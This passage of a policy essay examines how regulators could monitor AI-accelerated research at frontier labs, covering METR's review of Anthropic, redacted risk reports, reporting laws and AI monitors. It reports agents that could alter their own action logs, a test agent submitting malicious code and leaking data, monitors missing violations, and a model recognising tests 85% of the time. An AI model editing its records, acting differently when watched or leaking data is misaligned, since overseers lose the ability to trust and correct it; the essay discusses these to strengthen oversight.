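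Safeguard failures can be just as hard to see. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months in contractor conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that about 133 million exchanges went through without them. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but a regulator that relied on released models and public statements could not have known about the gap until the company disclosed it.

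### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic from August to October 2026 shows how much more an outsider can learn with access. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, and figures on headcount and staff use of AI. They also saw how much computing power Anthropic devoted to training in each area, its own analyses of the speed-up, and its forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

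METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer. This was reasonable for estimating a trend, since repeating Anthropic's tests would have taken much of the eleven weeks. But any error in Anthropic's scores would have carried over into METR's estimate. A regulator deciding whether a model was safe to use would need to try it.

METR planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this part of the work midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. In September, Anthropic had named the allocation of computing power as one of three things the public should be able to follow, along with AI's share of research and the oversight of agents. Anthropic published its own figures on all three, but METR's assessment does not verify the one for computing power.

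METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR had the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including estimates of progress in training methods and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some deletions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

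The later team's formal terms were better than those of an earlier review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication altogether, though Anthropic removed nothing. But that was a fairly light review of a single document, whereas the later team had seen data that a rival would want. The deeper evaluators look, the more of their evidence a company will want to keep secret, so a promise of deep access is a poor guide to how much the public will learn.

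A few months earlier, METR had examined the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Developers can evidently tolerate a good deal of publicity about risk. They seem more guarded about how fast their research is going and why, which is what officials need to know about AI-accelerated research.

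Voluntary access also puts an evaluator in an awkward position. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free computing credits for its analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An SEC examiner faces much less risk of losing access, because a registered broker cannot refuse an inspection over an unfavourable earlier one.

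Anthropic made this kind of access more regular in October. It promised in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and desks, but that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Outsiders can't repeat an analysis of secret data, so a second evaluator with the same access could check METR's work better than people who only read the published results.

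### The two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic's August report shows why it matters who sees the unredacted text. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". News coverage, such as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), repeated Anthropic's view that the speedup was still less than twofold.

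The private version was less reassuring. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just below 2 and that it added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was literally true, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader could have taken the public wording to mean anything from 1.2 to 1.9, and would not have known that the company considered 2 a real possibility.

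The difference affected how close Anthropic appeared to be to its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after that date. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

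An earlier report, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, had weaker evidence. METR found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. The report also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

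This unfairly makes Anthropic look worse than companies that give outsiders no access. Outsiders know about the August wording because Anthropic gave METR the private text and let it describe the difference. A legal duty to report would also apply to Anthropic's more secretive competitors.

### What developers already have to report

Three sets of rules require or encourage frontier developers to tell governments about internal use or incidents.

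| Rules | Internal use | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A summary, normally every three months, of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A published safety framework, largely on California's model | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred |
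| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | A safety report on each model by the time it goes on the market | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious security breach such as stolen weights |

The summary that California requires from AI developers comes closest to a regular report on internal use. Developers send it to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, and it is exempt from the public-records law. But each developer writes its own assessment and can propose a different schedule. The summary covers catastrophic risk, not the pace of research, so a developer could report truthfully each time without revealing that its research had doubled in speed.

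SB 53 has a sensible rule on redactions. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they must publish, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. METR's agreement with Anthropic had a similar provision. In both cases, readers at least know where information has been removed.

The EU's AI Act gives overseers one early signal. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The Commission then learns that a large model is coming, but not what the company will use it for. Because the Act exempts research, it is also unclear whether the requirement covers a model used only inside the company.

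New York has put its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department's inspectors are used to handling confidential records, but they may not receive the right ones. None of the three sets of rules requires a developer to report its acceleration factor, the share of research that AI leads, or the date staff began using a new model. The state laws' narrow definition of an incident also leaves out many near misses.

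### Whether secrecy from rivals justifies secrecy from regulators

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Avoiding speeding up other developers is a better reason for redaction than ordinary commercial secrecy. If Anthropic published a method that halved the cost of training, every rival could use it, and the whole industry would move faster. People who want AI development to slow down should not want such methods published.

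Competition gives AI developers a reason to keep research data from rivals, but not from a regulator, which trains no competing models. Securities law has long treated rivals and regulators differently. Trading firms don't publish orders under their own names, because rivals could work out their strategies, but they send those orders to an audit trail that only regulators may study. AI developers could likewise give regulators their research data without publishing it.

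Leaks are a reasonable worry, because hackers target evaluators as well as government agencies. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models. In the second, attackers probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. An agency holding the training secrets of every frontier developer would attract more determined attackers, including foreign governments.

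The best protection is to collect measurements and leave the methods with the company. A regulator needs to know, for example, that the computing power needed to reach a certain level of ability has halved in six months, but not how the company achieved it. A dispute over source code helped to defeat Regulation AT, and demanding AI companies' methods could provoke much the same dispute. Where officials do need to see a method, they can read it on the company's premises without taking a copy.

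If companies report data only to officials, nobody else can tell whether the officials are acting on it, a drawback that companies rarely mention. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) describes this problem in finance, where firms report AI trading failures to regulators and the reports seldom become public. Other firms may hear about a failure only through a confidential warning, often with details removed. In December 2024, the researchers searched public databases of AI incidents and could not find several trading incidents that the press or regulators had already reported.

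Gupta and colleagues propose a shared database where regulators would record significant incidents, such as AI-driven trades that move a price by more than 5%. To protect firms' secrets, entries would give percentages instead of amounts and omit dates and times. They tested the design on 2,999 artificial incidents, which shows that an analyst could find patterns in such data but not that real regulators would supply it.

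Publishing percentages and ratios would also work for AI research, because they hide the size of a company's operations well. A regulator could publish the share of research that AI leads across the industry without naming anyone. Leaving out the dates would not work, because nobody can calculate an acceleration factor without them. The regulator should keep the exact dates and, after a short delay, publish a rounded industry-wide factor with its margin of error. With only about five companies, it would also have to make sure that four of them could not work out the fifth's figure by subtraction.

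Congress could get some of this information without a new reporting law. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he would like legislators to see METR's full report. A subpoena could settle whether the hidden evidence is as strong as METR implies. But the information would cover only one company in October 2026, and at twice the old pace of development it would soon be out of date.

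### The minimum an AI regulator would need

The following set is small enough to collect soon. It combines Anthropic's three proposed measurements with what METR found useful and what securities regulators lacked in 2010.

| Data from each frontier developer | When | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| For each new model: the end of training, the first wide internal use, and the computing power used | Within a week of each date | Which models are already helping with research |
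| Scores on a common set of benchmarks, some of them secret | Within two weeks of first wide internal use | The acceleration factor, on one scale for all companies |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability | Every three months | How fast training methods are improving |
| Share of research that AI leads, and agent work per human workday | Monthly | Whether people are handing over more of the work |
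| Division of computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers | Every three months | Whether safety work is keeping up |
| Agent runs that monitors flagged, and the time until someone stopped them | Monthly | Whether people can still intervene |
| Escapes from test systems, disabled safeguards and other near misses | Within 72 hours, or 24 if the problem continues | Failures that have not yet hurt anyone |
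| Full logs of agents' actions | Kept for two years, produced within a day on request | What happened, and in what order |

The reporting intervals depend on how much progress a regulator is willing to miss. With quarterly reports and a month for analysis, a change could go unnoticed for four months. If AI has doubled the pace of development, that is eight months of progress at the old pace. Monthly reports would cut the delay to two months, or four months of progress at the old pace. Even monthly reports would not immediately reveal a lasting change of pace, because it takes several models to tell a new trend from a single jump. The table therefore includes AI's share of the work and the efficiency of training, which can change before benchmark scores do.

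Five companies sending 20 figures a month would produce 1,200 numbers a year, while the Consolidated Audit Trail takes in hundreds of billions of records a day. Most of the expense would be in the logs, for which the large-trader rule is a better model than the audit trail. The companies would store the logs themselves, and the regulator would ask for them only when it had a reason. The regulator would still have to set a standard format in advance, which the exchanges lacked in 2010.

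Common definitions matter as much as format. Brokers who report to the audit trail have to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, because nobody can reconstruct events if the clocks differ. Developers' figures are hard to compare for a similar reason. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have their own index of capabilities, and each company can decide for itself what counts as "AI led the work". The regulator would have to write one definition and apply it to a random sample of tasks from each company.

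Unlike a trading program, an AI agent with access to a company's computers might edit the record of its own actions, so overseers of AI research face a difficulty that securities regulators did not. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour and that developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as any other critical security system. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. Companies should therefore copy logs immediately to storage that no agent can alter, and inspectors should test whether agents can alter it.

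Inspectors also need a right of entry that does not depend on the company's goodwill and that lets them test unreleased models and compare a public report with its private version. The regulator needs enough staff to read the material it receives.

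## Whether overseers can speed up by using AI themselves

An AI regulator could use AI models to read this material, so its staff would not have to read it all. The models that write code for frontier developers can also compare a company's report with its raw figures, search logs for signs of trouble, run thousands of tests on a new model and draft rules. If they speed up officials as much as researchers, oversight could keep pace with AI development.

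Jón Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada make a similar argument about banks in an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). A bank that adopts AI gains an immediate advantage in trading and managing risk, so its competitors have to follow, and officials can do little to slow them down. In a shock, the banks' systems may all react to it and to one another at once. A crisis that used to take days or weeks could be over in minutes or hours, before a committee could meet. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore want supervisors to use AI in their daily work, and want the staff who supervise banks, rather than the IT department, to be in charge of it.

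### What automated surveillance has achieved in the markets

Stock-market regulators automated much of their surveillance long ago because there were too many records for people to review. In the mid-2010s, computers at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) took in up to 75 billion orders, quotes and trades a day. FINRA had about 3,500 employees. If all of them had read one record a second for eight hours, they would have read about 100 million, or 0.13% of the 75 billion. By the early 2020s the daily volume had reached hundreds of billions.

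FINRA's older programs search for patterns that people have specified, such as the signs of spoofing, so they can find only schemes that somebody has already understood. FINRA has since added deep learning programs, which learn from past cases what manipulation looks like and may detect a variant nobody has described. Staff still have to investigate whatever the programs flag.

The SEC uses similar methods to read documents. Scott Bauguess, then its acting chief economist, said in 2017 that its algorithms were five times better than chance at finding language in investment advisers' filings that might merit a referral to enforcement staff. That is useful, but it can still produce many false alarms. If one filing in a hundred deserved a referral, about five of every hundred the algorithms flagged would deserve one, and staff would have to read all hundred to find them.

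In September 2020 the SEC announced its first cases from a project that used data analysis to look for companies that had manipulated their earnings per share. Interface, a carpet tile maker, agreed to pay $5 million, and Fulton Financial, a bank, agreed to pay $1.5 million. The accounting dated from 2015 to early 2017, so more than three years passed before the SEC acted. A computer can pick out a suspicious set of accounts quickly, but lawyers then have to obtain documents, question witnesses and negotiate with the company.

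Automated surveillance can also fail without anyone noticing. In March 2024 US bank regulators fined JPMorgan Chase about $348 million because its trade surveillance had missed billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 trading venues. A more intelligent program given the same incomplete data would not have helped. Investigators missed Navinder Sarao's part in the Flash Crash for a similar reason.

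Danielsson and Uthemann think periodic reports and inspections are too slow for banks that run on AI. They suggest connecting a supervisor's AI directly to the banks' own systems, so the supervisor can find out how the banks would respond to a shock or a new rule. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose a larger design in which programs beside each trading model would enforce limits within milliseconds, each firm would run its own checks, and independent auditors would examine the results. Regulators would run agents that monitor the whole market, because collusion between firms may look normal in any one firm's records. The proposal includes a case study of trading programs that learn to spoof, but it is weak evidence of how the design would perform in a live market.

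### The stages that AI cannot shorten

A regulator has to wait for other people, however fast its computers are. Suppose a rule takes 24 months. Public comment and court review take up 9 of them, because outsiders need time to study the proposal and judges need time to hear challenges. If AI speeds up the other 15 months of work tenfold, that work takes 1.5 months. The rule still takes 10.5 months, so the regulator is only about 2.3 times as fast as before.

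| Speed of the other 15 months' work | Time to a rule | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24 months | none |
| 3 times as fast | 14 months | 1.7 times |
| 10 times as fast | 10.5 months | 2.3 times |
| Instant | 9 months | 2.7 times |

In this example, if AI made the regulator's own work ten times as fast, that would roughly cancel out an acceleration factor of 2. By the time the rule arrived, AI would have advanced as much as it used to in 21 months, compared with 24 before either side used AI. With a factor of 3, the figure would be 31.5 months, and even instant drafting would not bring it down to 24.

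A tenfold gain is probably an overestimate, because officials have to check what AI drafts and defend it in court. The SEC lost a case in 2011 over its economic analysis, and an agency that could not explain how its AI reached a cost estimate would risk losing too.

AI may also lengthen the comment stage. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million using automated software. Officials could handle identical comments as a group. Current models can write millions of different comments, including some that raise serious points the agency has to answer. The agency can use AI to sort them, but that may only keep the comment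 stage from getting longer.

Legal changes could save more time here than better software. US agencies can already issue a rule before taking comments if they have good cause, though opponents can challenge that cause in court. This approach is sensible for a temporary halt or a reporting requirement, which officials could easily reverse. It would have been a bad way to adopt the source-code requirement in Regulation AT, because public comments exposed a real problem with it.

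Daily supervision has no public comment period, so AI can help more with it. In Britain, two government pilots with frontier AI helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government computer systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Engineers can make such repairs without consulting the public and can check whether they worked. It is unclear from the figure how many of the weaknesses staff would have found anyway.

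The AI Security Institute had to use automated monitoring on its own tests in July 2026. In one test, an agent submitted a malicious change to a real software project that anyone can use. The institute says an automated alert went off on the morning of 28 July, staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and they had stopped every test run within an hour. But the alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving the test system. Dunton, in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports the institute's view that active monitoring of the test would have revealed the behaviour sooner. The institute could respond within an hour because it ran the test and owned the machines. A regulator monitoring a company's agents would also need the power to stop them.

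### How well AI checks AI

A regulator that watched developers' agents would depend heavily on AI monitors, as the developers already do. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of the institute's November letter to the prime minister. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 logs of agents' work, and people looked at about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. One person spending ten minutes on each flagged log would need more than nine years to read them all.

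Fifty logs could be enough if the monitor reliably put the worst ones at the top, but they are far too few to show whether it does. If people drew 50 logs at random from the 100,000 and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% were bad, which would still allow for nearly 6,000 bad logs. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, they would have to check about 3,000 random logs and find none bad, which a team of ten could do in a couple of weeks. A regulator could reasonably require a random check of this size, including logs that the monitor did not flag.

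The letter also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, used to monitor another model, missed 19% of known violations when it checked only the model's behaviour and 51% when it could also see the model's written reasoning. Extra information made the monitor much worse, so a regulator that gains access to more of a company's records cannot assume that its automated checks will improve. It has to measure their error rates again each time it changes the information they use. The figures also cover only violations that the testers already knew about, so they provide little evidence of how often a monitor misses a kind of violation that nobody has thought of.

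A second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two monitors each missed 19% of violations independently, both would miss only 3.6%. If they missed the same violations, together they would still miss 19%. Danielsson and Uthemann warn of the same problem in banking, where many firms buy AI from a few suppliers who train it on overlapping data, so the firms' systems may reach the same wrong conclusion. A regulator that checks a developer's model with another model from the same developer takes on this risk unnecessarily.

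Tests before release have a different weakness, because a model that behaves well in a test it recognises may behave differently in use. GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of the institute's runs, even though the testers had tried to disguise them. AI lets testers run ten times as many tests, but most of the extra results would show only how the model behaves when it recognises a test. The same problem affects Danielsson and Uthemann's idea of asking banks' AI how it would respond to a crisis, because a system that detected its supervisor was asking might give a reassuring answer.

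*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models to track the properties that make it possible to catch an agent misbehaving. It found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A monitoring system that works well when a regulator approves it may therefore work less well on the next model.

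Assessing a company's safety plan also takes open-ended judgement, which models were still poor at in METR's November tests. AI is much better suited to checks with a definite answer. A program that compared each claim in a report with the underlying data could catch an error like the miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey in minutes. It could also list every difference between the public and private versions of a risk report, though a person would still have to decide which were misleading.

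### Staff, money and access

Britain has gone further than most countries in building a body that can do this work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, reports that the AI Security Institute had about 100 employees in May 2026 and £360 million in government backing. Its American counterpart, CAISI, was to receive about $10 million for the year. The institute's staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies, and they use automated tools to send a model thousands of test questions. The institute published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model.

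The October 2026 Budget gave the institute another £120 million to do research, test new models and develop technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. Both sums are part of a package of more than £700 million, most of which is for other purposes, including biosecurity, cyber defences and British technology firms.

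The institute may find it easier to raise money than to hire. Below the senior leaders, its staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. If the whole £120 million went on salaries, it would pay for about 830 years of work at that maximum, but only 40 at £3 million a year. The institute therefore depends on people who accept far less than they could earn elsewhere, often for what some call a government "tour of duty". This has worked for a staff of 100, but it might not work for the several hundred people that a full regulator would need, especially if they had to stay long enough to know each company well.

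AI could ease the shortage by letting each specialist do more, but the best tools come from the companies that the specialists examine. Danielsson and Uthemann estimate that a good private AI system costs hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and doubt that most authorities could afford to build their own. They also warn against relying on foreign suppliers, who might leak confidential data. As a compromise, they suggest working with suppliers in the authority's own country, but this is of limited use to a country without a frontier developer.

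Britain's new biosecurity laboratory shows how large this dependence can become. The government is putting in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models. This arrangement is fairly harmless because the laboratory will look for biological threats and will not supervise AI companies. But a body that inspected OpenAI and Anthropic would be in a much weaker position if they supplied most of its tools and could decline to renew them.

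Money does not buy the institute access to models either. It has no regulatory power, and developers do not tell its researchers how they trained their best models. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. By 12 October the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, so any interruption was probably short. But if the report is right, the world's best-funded testers could only ask for access. On 30 November the prime minister still only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

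Recruiting from the industry also creates conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, which was expensive for him but removed the conflict. In September the chair of the House of Commons science committee raised a harder case in a letter published by UK Parliament. The chair of ARIA, a government research agency, had accepted a global lobbying role after previously advising the prime minister on AI. An official who hopes to work for a company later has a reason to treat it gently now, even if he is banned from owning its shares. Waiting periods before officials can join a company they have overseen would help but would also make recruitment harder.

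Parliament also has to be able to question the overseers. In July, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked to meet the institute and waited almost two months for it to confirm. The institute was dealing with its own security incident for part of that time, but legislators deciding whether to give it more money and legal powers should not have to wait so long for a meeting.

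### Bought capacity against stronger internal models

Governments can buy some of the capacity they need. FINRA monitors far more trading than people could read, and the institute became a leading tester of frontier models within a few years. AI has also become much cheaper to use, so a small agency can now afford a great deal of automated checking. A government with about five American developers to watch could realistically hire a few hundred good staff and give them modern tools.

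But the companies get each new tool first. *Welcome to December 6, 2026* (Wissner-Gross, 2026) repeats an estimate that Anthropic's internal models are about 1.7 months ahead of its public ones. The estimate comes from a social media post, so it is weak evidence, and the lead probably varies by model. A company can also run its models with far more computing power than an agency could pay for.

A lead of less than two months is small compared with the delays governments impose on themselves. An agency that took a year to approve each new model for official use would be nearly 14 months behind the company's researchers. Faster approval would close most of that gap, at least until companies began to withhold their best models for longer, which they may do if those models become more valuable for research than for sale.

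Using models with downloadable weights would make an agency more independent, because it could run them on its own computers and no developer could withdraw them or see what officials were asking. Wissner-Gross puts these models three to six months behind the best public ones, so the agency would be about five to eight months behind Anthropic's researchers. Such models are good enough for comparing reports and sorting logs, but perhaps not for catching misbehaviour by a stronger model, since researchers have not shown that a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one.

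Inspectors would need the strongest models for that task as soon as the companies' own staff had them. A law could require each developer to give inspectors access to a new internal model on the same day its researchers get it. This would cost the government little and would not depend on the company's goodwill. Inspectors could then check one developer's logs with another developer's model, to avoid shared blind spots. The companies would object to letting a rival's model read their research records, so the regulator would have to run the model on computers the rival could not access.
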